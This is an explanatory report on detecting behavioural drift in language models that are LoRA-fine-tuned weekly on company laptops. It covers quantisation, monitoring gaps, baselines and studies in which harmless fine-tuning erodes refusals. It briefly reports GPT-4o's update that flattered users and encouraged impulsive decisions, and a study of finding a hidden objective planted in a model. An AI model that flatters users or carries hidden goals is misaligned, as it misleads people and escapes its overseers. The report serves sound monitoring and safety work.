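# Detecting Behavioural Drift in Models Fine-Tuned on Local Devices

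## What is drift in a model that is fine-tuned on the user's device?

A language model is a program that responds to a question or an instruction by continuing the text one small piece at a time. Most people use these models through a service that runs on a provider's computers. An organisation can also run a smaller model on its own laptops, phones or site servers (endpoints), where the model can be trained further on the documents of whoever uses the device. This further training is called fine-tuning. Behavioural drift is a change in how a model responds to the same inputs under the same settings. Fine-tuning is meant to cause such a change, but it can also cause changes that nobody wanted or tested for.

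The example throughout is an invented company with 2,000 laptops. Each laptop runs a compressed copy of a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, learned during training) and fine-tunes that copy every week on its user's documents. The uncompressed original runs on a company server. The original and its settings are the production baseline, because the company has tested them together and accepts how the model behaves. If every weekly run yields a new version, the laptops produce 104,000 versions a year, none of which the company has tested.

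### From a prompt to a distribution

The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model the same size as the one in the example, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to the configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The runtime, which is the software that runs the model, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. Depending on its settings, the runtime either always takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

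Drift therefore starts as a shift in probabilities, which may not show in any single answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original model refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.98, and that a laptop's copy refuses it with probability 0.90 after some weeks of fine-tuning. A tester who asks each model once will see two refusals 88% of the time. Over a thousand such requests, the original would comply about 20 times and the laptop's copy about 100 times. If the runtime always takes the most probable token, both models may refuse every time even though their probabilities differ.

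### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning makes the text in a training set more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as a sum over training examples, each with an input x and a target text y:

maximise Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum adds the log probabilities of the target tokens. A token's log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it after the input and the earlier target tokens. It is zero when that probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the sum. If a user's reports keep mentioning a project by name, the name becomes a more likely continuation.

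In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. On the laptops, this would require a second set of 8 billion weights for each user, plus working memory to train each weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this storage and memory use by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added weights, called the adapter.

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices that multiply the data passing through. Take one such matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), where the rank r is a small number that the developer chooses. An input x to that matrix then gives the output

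h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

with α a constant that scales the adapter's contribution. Training changes only A and B, which hold r(d + k) numbers between them, against d × k in the full matrix; *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the same count.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers and a width of 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter model. In each layer, the query matrix, which helps relate each token to the tokens before it, has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for that matrix has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or 0.39% as many. The value matrix is smaller, 4,096 by 1,024, so its adapter has 40,960 weights. Adapting both matrices in all 32 layers takes about 3.4 million weights, roughly 0.04% of the model. At 16 bits each, they fit in a 7-megabyte file.

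The adapter is small only in how many numbers it stores. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can shift all 16.8 million entries, and the runtime applies it to every input, including inputs that resemble nothing in the training documents. The rank limits the pattern of the change but not its strength. An administrator therefore cannot tell from the size of a 7-megabyte adapter on a laptop how far the model's answers have moved.

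Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing and any later difference comes from training. They also point out that software can either keep the adapter separate or merge it by storing W₀ + BA as a single matrix, and can undo the merge by subtracting BA. If the adapter is in its own file, deleting that file restores the earlier model. Once merged, the matrix doesn't show which part of it came from the adapter. Small changes can also build up if the weekly run continues last week's adapter instead of starting a new one.

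### Quantisation

The laptops also differ from the server in using quantisation, which stores weights at lower numerical precision so that a model fits on a smaller device. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the formats of llama.cpp, a program that many people use to run models on ordinary computers. One of the simpler 4-bit formats divides the weights into blocks of 32. It stores one scale s for each block and a whole number q between −8 and 7 for each weight, and the runtime uses s × q in place of the original weight. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.034 is stored as q = 3, and the runtime uses 0.030.

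Within the range of the codes, the rounding error is at most half a step. Under the usual approximation, one more bit per weight cuts the variance of that error to about a quarter. Smaller blocks also reduce the error, because a single large weight then coarsens the step for fewer neighbours. The more recent formats, called K-quants, divide blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups with their own scales. Kurt used a popular K-quant, Q4_K_M, to shrink a 16-bit file of Llama 3.1 8B by 69%, from 15,317 MiB to roughly 4,700 MiB, which a laptop can hold in memory.

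This part applies directly to local devices, since the formats are designed for them. It also means that a laptop's model differs from the production baseline even on its first day, because rounding alone can change some answers before any fine-tuning. If the adapter is stored separately from the 4-bit weights at higher precision, removing it restores the first-day copy exactly. If the software merges the two and rounds again, subtracting the adapter will generally not recover the old weights.

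### Four events with one name

People who run machine-learning systems use "drift" for at least four different events. These events call for different responses and have different effects on the results of a test that sends the same prompts under the same settings.

| What changes | In the laptop example | Same prompts, same settings |
|---|---|---|
| What users ask (input drift) | A lawyer moves from leases to patents | The model responds as before |
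| The right answer | The company raises its limit for hotel bills | The model responds as before, and some answers are now wrong |
| The model's weights | The weekly run trains the adapter on the lawyer's files | The responses shift |
| The surrounding system | An update brings a new runtime or new standing instructions | The shift disappears once the tester restores the old settings |

The first two come from an older literature, which mostly considers a trained model that stays fixed while the world around it changes. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines concept drift as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs X and correct outputs y, which it factors as P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y|X). P(X) describes which inputs arrive, and P(y|X) describes which output is correct for a given input. That review counts a change in either factor as concept drift, while *Understanding Continual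 Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses "real concept drift" only for a change in P(y|X) and calls a change in P(X) "virtual drift".

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of changed text inputs, such as a new topic in customer chats or prompts that differ in character from those used in testing. Fine-tuning changes the probability that the model gives to an answer. This is separate from the inputs and the right answers, and it can change even when users ask the same questions and the right answers stay the same.

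*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) is about this third quantity. Kaplan lists several ways a released model's weights change: providers update a model under an unchanged name, businesses fine-tune it for a specialised task, and training pipelines feed a model's own filtered outputs back into it. Fine-tuning on the laptops is an example of the second, and it happens 2,000 times a week.

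Changes in the surrounding system are easy to mistake for changes in the model. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer. A bug then kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. Finally, the company added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) asking for shorter replies, which, combined with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the code. The service through which other software calls the models was unaffected. An employee with a laptop would find it just as hard to tell a bad runtime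 update from a bad adapter, so any comparison of models has to keep the prompt, runtime and settings fixed.

The third event, weekly fine-tuning, is the main concern for the laptops because it replaces the tested behaviour separately on each machine, and no one reviews the result. The other three events leave the company's tests of the model largely valid. When users ask new things, the tested model still answers, though perhaps on questions outside the tests. When the right answer changes, it changes for the server too, and the company can correct both at once. A new runtime or system prompt normally comes from the IT department, which can record the change and test it first.

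A change in what a user asks can lead to a change in the model, because the laptop trains the model on whatever its user has been working on. A new subject this month can therefore alter the weights next month. A company that notices a shift in what one department asks has some reason to expect its models to shift as well.

### Intended change and side effects

The company wants some of this drift. A model fine-tuned on an engineer's documents should recognise the abbreviations, follow the house style and complete the part numbers. If its answers were still identical to those of the model on the server after three months, the fine-tuning would have failed.

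Fine-tuning can also cause unintended changes, because the training objective is a sum over only the training examples. It has no term for how the model answers a request for help with fraud, but the same weights produce both that answer and the engineer's reports. A training step that makes the reports more probable therefore improves the objective, regardless of how it changes the answer. Kaplan calls a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction, its dispositions. He cites research in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

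Training meant to improve a model can have unwanted side effects even when a company with ample resources does it centrally. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Because this was large-scale training by a different method from the one used on the laptops, it isn't evidence of how often weekly LoRA runs go wrong.

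A metric that only measures how far a laptop's answers are from the baseline will count both the part numbers and the lost refusals, and the part numbers may well make up most of the distance. An alarm based on total change would go off every week for laptops that work exactly as planned. The company also cannot always tell wanted changes from unwanted ones by looking at the behaviour alone. For example, being more ready to explain how a piece of malware works is useful on a security analyst's laptop but probably unwanted on the one at reception.

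### What central monitoring supplies

When a model runs as a central service, its operator usually has a log of inputs and outputs, so it can compare this week's answers with last month's or resend old prompts. There is also usually one known version, or a handful, so complaints from a thousand users can all count as evidence about the same weights. Ratings, corrections and expert labels give some indication of whether the answers are good, and the operator can roll everyone back to an earlier version.

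All four played a part in the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the launch, however, the same checks had wrongly favoured the update. Offline test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured flattery.

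Anthropic had even more difficulty, though it had only three changes to find. Each affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule, so performance seemed to decline broadly and inconsistently, which was hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic did not initially reproduce the problems in its own use or tests, and the bug alone took more than a week to identify.

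Central monitoring is immature even where it has everything it needs. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered practitioners' views for NIST, the American standards institute, through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They report difficulties in agreeing on a baseline and on how large a deviation should trigger action, in detecting drift at all, and in piecing together logs from distributed systems. Monitoring can also intrude on users' privacy, and reliable labels are often late, expensive or missing.

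Operators monitor inputs partly because labels are missing. Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that sells monitoring software, argue that a shift in the data can give early warning when nobody can judge the answers quickly. This is sensible if the model's weights stay fixed. But if a laptop's owner asks much the same questions every week, a monitor that checks only the questions would raise no alert while the adapter kept changing the answers.

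## Why does running models locally make drift hard to see?

OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because every user had the same weights and the complaints all reached one company. Each of the 2,000 laptops in the example has its own adapter, and the answers stay on the machine that produced them.

### Logs and privacy

A prompt to a local model never leaves the device, so no central log of it exists unless someone writes software to make one. Platform vendors advertise this as a benefit. In its platform card for Phi Silica, the small language model built into Windows laptops with an AI chip, Microsoft promises that inputs and outputs remain local. On Android phones, a system service called AICore runs Google's built-in model, Gemini Nano. *Gemini Nano on device* (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026) states that AICore does not keep the input or output after processing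 a request, though the app that sent the request can still store both.

The company could therefore log everything on each laptop, but it would then have 2,000 separate logs full of its employees' work. The barriers that Rao and colleagues collected for NIST include two privacy problems. Activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can legally share without consent, and timestamps and details of activity can identify a user even if the record omits their name. Personal adapters make this worse, since any result about one adapter is a result about one employee.

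Even the answers to the company's own test prompts can be sensitive. A poorly fine-tuned model may repeat passages of its training data, a risk that Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* lists as "regurgitation". The training data on these laptops are contracts, emails and personnel files. Some methods combine results from many devices without collecting the text, but lose some detail.

### Two thousand versions, few answers from each

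Suppose that three releases of the base model are in use at once, because some laptops were off when the last update went out, and that the laptops also run four versions of the runtime. If these are spread evenly, the number of distinct systems grows like this:

| What differs between laptops | Distinct systems in use | Laptops per system |
|---|---|---|
| Base release | 3 | 667 |
| Base release and runtime | 12 | 167 |
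| Base release, runtime and personal adapter | 2,000 | 1 |

The three differences allow 24,000 combinations, but only 2,000 can exist at once. Only laptops that have never completed a weekly run would share a system with others. If there were just 12 systems, a fault in one would bring similar complaints from around 167 people, but with 2,000, a bad adapter affects one person, who may not notice. TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* recommends watching for more complaints and for staff overriding the AI more often. Those signals would still reveal a bad runtime update here, but they are much weaker when each laptop has a different fault.

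Each laptop also produces too few answers to show much about its own drift. Gaymond, a product manager for Android AI, mentions people using a feature perhaps 10 or 20 times a day, though this was a rough impression he gave while reassuring a developer about battery life on phones. At 15 uses on each of five working days, a laptop produces 75 answers before the weekly run replaces its adapter. If the new adapter spoils one answer in a hundred, there is a 47% chance (0.99⁷⁵) that the user sees no spoiled answer all week. The same fault in one central model with 2,000 such users would spoil about 1,500 of that week's 150,000 answers.

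Drift is much harder to detect when it affects only rare requests. In the earlier example, fine-tuning lowered the probability that a model refuses a certain harmful request from 0.98 to 0.90. If one request in a thousand is of this kind, the model on a single laptop receives one about every 13 weeks and complies about once in two and a half years. If all 2,000 copies had drifted this way, together they would comply about 15 times a week, compared with about 3 times if none had drifted, and those 15 answers would probably be on 15 different machines.

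Users are also unlikely to report them, since a person who asks for help with fraud and gets it has no reason to complain. For ordinary mistakes, the user is often the only judge, and sees the laptop's answer but not the one the production baseline would have given. Asking users for ratings is of limited help. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Experts could grade the answers instead, but they would have to read the user's documents.

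### The cost of testing on the device

The company can make up for the shortage of evidence by sending every laptop the same test prompts. If the test has 500 prompts and each answer is 200 tokens long, each laptop must generate 100,000 tokens. Google reports 52 tokens per second for Gemma 4 E2B, one of its small open models, on an Android graphics processor. At that speed the test takes 32 minutes, or more than five hours with ten randomly sampled answers per prompt. The company's 8-billion-parameter model would probably be slower on the same hardware.

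A server shortens such a job by batching, or processing many prompts at once. In *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an engineer who works on phone models writes that batching is rare on phones because the models nearly always serve one user and memory is limited. On a phone with 8 GB of memory, an app can count on about 2 GB before the system may shut it down. Laptops have more memory, but not necessarily enough to hold both the 4-bit copy and the 16-bit original, which is more than three times as large. The reference answers would therefore normally have to come from the server.

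Power limits when a test can run. Gaymond says that continuous use drains a phone's battery fairly quickly, and that developers often leave large jobs for the night, when the phone is charging. The written version of the talk adds that, as of August 2026, Google's ML Kit interface to Gemini Nano accepts requests only from the app in the foreground, so a drift test through it would need the app open on the screen, even overnight. The company's laptops use their own runtime and are not subject to this rule, but they still can't run tests while closed in a bag.

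The results then have to reach the company. A laptop that comes back online after two weeks may deliver results for an adapter that no longer exists. Some site servers have no outside connection, and Rao and colleagues raise the question of how to monitor such a system but could not settle it. When a laptop sends nothing, the company can't tell whether it is offline, broken or tampered with.

### How people fine-tune local models in 2026

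"Local fine-tuning" can mean that each device trains on its own user's data, as in the laptop example, or that a developer trains an adapter on a workstation or in a data centre and ships the same file to many devices. The documentation from Apple, Microsoft and Google mostly describes the second kind.

Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* requires a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with a graphics processor. It suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and over 5,000 for a complex one. The developer puts the finished adapter, which takes up about 160 MB, on a server for users' devices to download. Microsoft (2025) announced LoRA support for Phi Silica at its developer conference. The developer submits a training job to Microsoft's cloud, where it typically takes 45 to 60 minutes, and then downloads the adapter for use in a Windows app.

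Google trains its own adapters for Gemini Nano. *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) describes how Google scores each feature in each supported language, using human raters, language-model raters and statistical metrics, and then decides whether the feature needs an adapter. Developers who want their own fine-tuned model use a separate runtime, LiteRT-LM, according to *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences* (Shi, 2026).

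O'Reilly (2026), in *Running golf swing analysis on an Android device*, describes an example of that route. He used a large Gemini model to write coaching advice for golf videos, then trained an adapter for a smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, to imitate it. The adapter had 4.5 million weights, 0.057% of the model. Training used around 40 GB of his laptop's 64 GB of memory, partly because his examples included images, so a well-equipped laptop can do this kind of training. He then merged the adapter into the model and converted the result for the phone.

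Models can also be trained on the user's own device. Swift Package Registry lists a library that trains LoRA adapters on Apple devices without using a server or sending data off the machine. Its developers built it partly because Apple's toolkit trains offline on a Mac and the existing on-device code was only an example. The listing shows that the tools exist, but it doesn't show how many organisations use them. Weekly training on 2,000 laptops goes well beyond what the three vendors document, so applying their advice to it is partly inference.

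Shipping an adapter from a central place gives someone a chance to test it first. Apple tells developers to evaluate every adapter against every version of the base model, including for safety. A company that trained one adapter for each of 20 departments could do this every week. With 2,000 personal adapters, a person who spent five minutes on each would need 167 hours a week. Training on the device avoids collecting users' documents centrally, but it also removes the easiest opportunity to test the adapters.

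Small training sets add to the risk. Microsoft recommends at least a few thousand examples and warns that a model fine-tuned on narrow data can lose some of its general ability. One employee's documents from a single week may well be few and narrow.

### When the base model changes under an adapter

Training fits an adapter's matrices, B and A, to one particular set of original weights, W₀. If an update replaces W₀ with W₁, the layer computes

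h = W₁x + (α/r)BAx

and nothing in the training took W₁ into account. If the new matrix has different dimensions, the addition fails and the software reports an error. If the dimensions match, it runs. The answers may be nearly as good as before when W₁ is close to W₀, or considerably worse when it isn't. Testing the new base model alone wouldn't settle this, because the sum is a third model that nobody has tested. tianpan.co's *The Adapter Compatibility Cliff* (2026) warns of both the crash and the silent decline. It is a personal blog and weak evidence for how often either happens, but both possibilities follow from the formula.

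Apple made the dependence explicit. Each version of its toolkit contains the model files for a certain range of operating-system versions, and a developer whose users are on several versions must train an adapter for each. The system also checks that the adapter matches the base model. In August 2025, a developer on the Apple Developer Forums reported that an adapter had trained successfully but would not load on a beta release of macOS because it was incompatible with the current base model. A failed load is annoying for the developer, but much safer than an adapter that loads and gives worse answers without any warning.

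Apple has since dropped the feature. According to its toolkit page, version 26.0.0 is the last release and is incompatible with version 27 and later of its operating systems. A developer who asked about an update in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* learned that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. An Apple engineer said the same in scwl's thread *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit* and pointed developers to a newer framework, Core AI. An app that relied on an adapter will therefore behave differently after the upgrade unless its developer finds a substitute.

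Microsoft's documentation is less clear on this point. A developer picks the latest version of Phi Silica when starting a training job, but the sample code later loads the adapter from a file without naming a version. Windows Update replaces the model automatically. For PCs with Intel processors, Microsoft released version 1.2511.1326.0 in January (Microsoft, 2026) and announced version 1.2608.951.0 in August (Microsoft, *KB5124880*, 2026). Neither notice lists any changes in behaviour. The LoRA instructions leave open whether an old adapter will fail or keep running after such an update. The platform card does advise organisations to watch for drift after operating-system updates and to retrain or update their adapters if they find it.

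On Android, Google is responsible for matching its own adapters to each version of Gemini Nano, but an app can still get a new model without any change to its code. Chou and Chang (2026) promise in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that code written for Gemma 4 will work automatically on devices with Gemini Nano 4, the next version of the built-in model. A developer who ships a complete model through LiteRT-LM, as O'Reilly did, avoids this problem because the base model changes only when the developer changes it.

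The hypothetical company distributes its own base model, so no vendor's check applies. It could store a fingerprint of the base model's file with each adapter and have the runtime reject any adapter whose fingerprint doesn't match the installed base model. Every laptop would then need a new adapter after a base update, and 2,000 models would change in the same week.

### Unregistered models and official guidance

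A company may not know which of its machines run a model. An employee can download an open model of about 5 GB and a free runtime, and start using it without the invoices and regular network traffic that a cloud subscription leaves. The only traces may be a large file and a program on the disk. The company then has no production baseline for the model and no record of its version or settings.

The evidence here concerns a related problem. A participant in the NIST workshops described "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices, as an obstacle. Rao and colleagues connect this with staff who use AI services through private accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool. Staff could install local models for the same reasons, but that is an inference, and the remark doesn't show how many do. Monitoring is patchy even for systems that organisations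 know about. TechTarget cites a 2025 Pacific.ai survey in which 48% of organisations reported monitoring their production AI for accuracy, drift and misuse. The figure is self-reported and doesn't separate local models from central ones.

In NIST's March 2026 publication, Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, such as whether a system still works as intended and whether it is secure against misuse, and document what practitioners find difficult. One participant called open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The publication doesn't include a procedure that the company could adopt, and it lists as open questions who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation. These questions are pressing for the laptops because, if the company tests every quarter, each laptop goes through about 13 adapters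 between tests, and a fault that appears in one and disappears with the next may leave no trace.

Microsoft's platform card suggests tracking response times, error rates, whether answers are complete, and changes in how often the content filter intervenes. A laptop could report these measurements without sending any conversations. They would reveal a broken runtime quickly, but could easily miss a model that still answers promptly and fluently but gives worse legal advice.

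### What the holder of the device can see

Local access also has advantages over an API. An API customer sends text and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, and has to trust the provider about what produced it. The company has the weights, so it can check whether a file has changed at all, read the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and run the laptop's model with and without its adapter on the same prompt. Rao and colleagues cite research describing a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation needs access to a model's internals.

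Test conditions are also easier to hold steady on a local device. An API service handles many customers' requests together on hardware the customers can't see, and it may change its software at any time. A laptop usually serves one person, who can freeze the runtime and settings for the length of a test. Microsoft claims in its platform card that Phi Silica's responses stay consistent across sessions, though it publishes no evaluation figures for the model. Outputs may still differ between laptops, because hardware can affect them too.

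The company can also keep old adapters. At 7 MB each, a year's 104,000 adapters would take up about 730 GB, which fits on a single disk. An investigator could then check one laptop's adapters week by week to find the training run in which a behaviour first appeared. The archive would need protection, since an adapter can contain traces of the documents it was trained on.

These advantages are greatest when the company supplies the model itself. Apps reach Phi Silica or Gemini Nano through the operating system, and the company decides what to expose and when to update, so a built-in model resembles an API service in that respect even though it runs on the user's device.

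The laptop also holds the user's real questions and the training documents. A test can use the tasks the user gives the model and send only a score off the machine. The documents may help even more. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. The model had been altered deliberately, so the result doesn't show how easy it is to find accidental drift. An investigator at the invented company would at least have access to the training data, if the weekly run keeps a list of the files it used.

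## What should a local model be compared with?

Drift is a difference between two models, so its size depends on which two the company compares. Suppose the company sends a set of harmful requests to one laptop, and the laptop's model refuses 70% of them. The table compares that score with six possible references. All the figures are invented.

| Reference | Refuses | Gap to the laptop's 70% | Question it answers |
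|---|---|---|---|
| Production model on the server | 90% | 20 points | How far is this model from the one the company approved? |
| Untouched 4-bit copy on the same laptop | 88% | 18 points | What has fine-tuning changed since the first day? |
| Matched benign control | 80% | 10 points | What did this user's documents add to the effect of ordinary fine-tuning? |
| Median of the other laptops | 76% | 6 points | Is this laptop unusual? |
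| The same laptop last week | 70.4% | 0.4 points | What did the latest run change? |
| Written standard | at least 85% | 15 points | Is this good enough? |

The matched benign control is the same model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data. All six gaps are correct, but an administrator who looks only at last week's score would conclude that nothing is happening.

### What each reference can hide

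The company probably cares most about how far a local model differs from the production model, because the production model is the one it tested. But that difference can have several causes. A model that was badly converted to 4-bit and a model that a user fine-tuned on phishing emails could both score 20 points below the production model.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the untouched copy removes most of that ambiguity, because both run on the laptop with the same rounding and runtime. The runtime can produce this reference by leaving the adapter off. If the adapter has been merged into the model, the laptop needs a second model file. This comparison can't detect a fault that both models share. If the conversion had lowered scores by 15 points instead of 2, both models would have lost those points and the comparison would look the same.

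Last week's model is the best reference for dating a sudden change but the worst for detecting slow drift. The laptop in the table lost 18 points over 45 weeks, or 0.4 points a week. If the company's test reliably detects changes of 5 points, a weekly comparison would be unlikely to raise an alarm in any of those weeks. A comparison with the untouched copy would have shown a drop of more than 5 points in week 13. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks how changes to the weights accumulate in dangerous directions during fine-tuning. It is an inference that they also accumulate from one weekly run to the next. If each run starts a new adapter, the weekly comparison is misleading in a different way, because a normal adapter looks like a large change when the previous week's was bad.

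Comparing laptops with each other shows which ones differ from the rest, but all 2,000 use the same base model and training recipe, so they may well decline together. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on up to five harmless datasets each, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused less than the originals. If most of the company's laptops fall from 88% to 76%, a laptop still at 88% will look abnormal. Departments also differ for good reasons. Comparing lawyers' laptops only with each other allows for that, but it misses any decline they all share.

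A written standard stays the same when models change. It might require a model to refuse at least 85% of a fixed set of harmful requests and to answer at least 95% of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. Without the second requirement, a model that refused everything would pass.

A case from Seth and colleagues shows why a standard is needed even when there is a good record of the earlier model. They fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions and tested it with adversarial prompts about fair lending. Its score fell from 8.3% to zero. Their best repair brought it back to 8.3%, which matches the earlier model but fails any reasonable standard for lending. The same fine-tuning lowered the score on general harmful requests only from 91.5% to 87.5%. However, a standard can also miss drift, because a laptop model whose score falls from 99% to 86% still passes, and the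 score doesn't show what caused the fall.

For routine checks, the untouched copy is the most useful of the six, and the company can use the written standard alongside it to decide whether a model may stay in use. The others help explain a difference once the company has found one.

### Splitting the gap into steps

With the production model, the untouched copy and the benign control, the company can divide the 20-point gap into three parts:

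production − user = (production − copy) + (copy − control) + (control − user)

90 − 70 = (90 − 88) + (88 − 80) + (80 − 70) = 2 + 8 + 10

Conversion accounts for 2 points, fine-tuning itself for 8, and the content of the user's documents for 10. Each part needs a different response. The company could reduce the conversion loss by using a different 4-bit format. The 8 points from fine-tuning would affect every laptop, so the remedy is a gentler training recipe or some examples of refusals in the training data. Only the last 10 points are a reason to examine this user's documents.

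The parts always add up to the total change because the intermediate scores cancel, so the sum isn't evidence that the parts are labelled correctly. Rounding might damage a fine-tuned model more than the original. If so, measuring the effect of conversion before that of fine-tuning understates it. A net figure can also hide changes in opposite directions. For example, a 2-point drop in the refusal rate could mean that the copy stopped refusing 5% of the requests and started refusing another 3%.

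Small steps are also hard to measure. Suppose each model answers the same 500 requests once, and the company treats the two models' answers as independent. The 95% interval is then roughly 5 to 15 points for the 10-point step and about −2 to 6 points for the 2-point step, so the company couldn't tell the smaller step from no change. Comparing the two models' answers request by request usually narrows these intervals.

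Kaplan provides a real example of the last two steps. With its reasoning switched on, the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.1% of harmful requests. It refused 78.6% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 62.3% after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice. The 24.8-point drop therefore splits into 8.5 points for fine-tuning itself and 16.3 for the harmful content. The figures happen to resemble the invented ones, but Kaplan used only 35 harmful requests, and the 8.5-point drop was within the noise.

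### Does harmless fine-tuning weaken refusals?

The middle step matters because it would occur on every laptop, including those whose users have no objectionable data. In an early report of the effect, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers. Both models then produced more harmful responses on average, though the change varied across types of harm.

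Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with harmful requests more often after training on maths, sentiment labels and code. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the laptops, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They loaded Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B in 4-bit form and trained LoRA adapters, though on a data-centre processor. They repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, and tested the results with 440 unsafe requests. With every dataset, both models fulfilled substantially more of those requests after training than before.

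The size of the effect varies widely with the training data, the model and the test prompts. Seth and colleagues averaged refusal rates over seven sets of test prompts. Llama 3.1 8B started at 80.3%, and its rate fell by 2.8 points after training on maths, 23.8 after medical data, 28.4 after legal data, 29.2 after code and 39.9 after Dolly. Training on code lowered the rate by 64.5 points in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B but hardly at all in Qwen3 4B. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of one set of harmful requests and 22.1% of another. The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from single training runs by a company that publishes a toolkit for repairing such damage.

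Kaplan's models fine-tuned on correct advice refused harmful requests less often than the originals, by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off. He had not planned either comparison and calls both exploratory. With his 35 requests, he could reliably detect changes of about 20 points in Llama and 23 in Qwen, so the Llama result is at the limit of detection. The same fine-tuning did not make either model more inclined to seek resources or influence for itself. Fine-tuning on harmless data may therefore weaken a model's refusals without changing its character more generally.

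The strongest evidence against treating this as a general rule comes from *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four models on five harmless datasets and scored their responses to 1,840 unsafe prompts after each of five passes (epochs) through the training data. Safety generally worsened during the first two epochs and then recovered. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that started out rather unsafe improved.

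The groups probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted harmful responses, whereas Seth and colleagues and Kaplan counted refusals. A model can stop refusing and still give a safe answer, for instance by explaining why a plan is dangerous. Training length may explain some of the remaining disagreement, since Seth and colleagues trained for one epoch, the point at which Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety decline. But Fraser and colleagues found no recovery over five epochs, so longer training does not reliably restore safety. Weekly runs on a laptop would probably be short, and so would end around the stage where Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the decline.

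Findings differ even for the same model and the same kind of data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the model's rate of harmful responses rose only from 5.1% to 6.9% after training on that dataset. They also found that the result depended on the test, with the fine-tuned model safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another.

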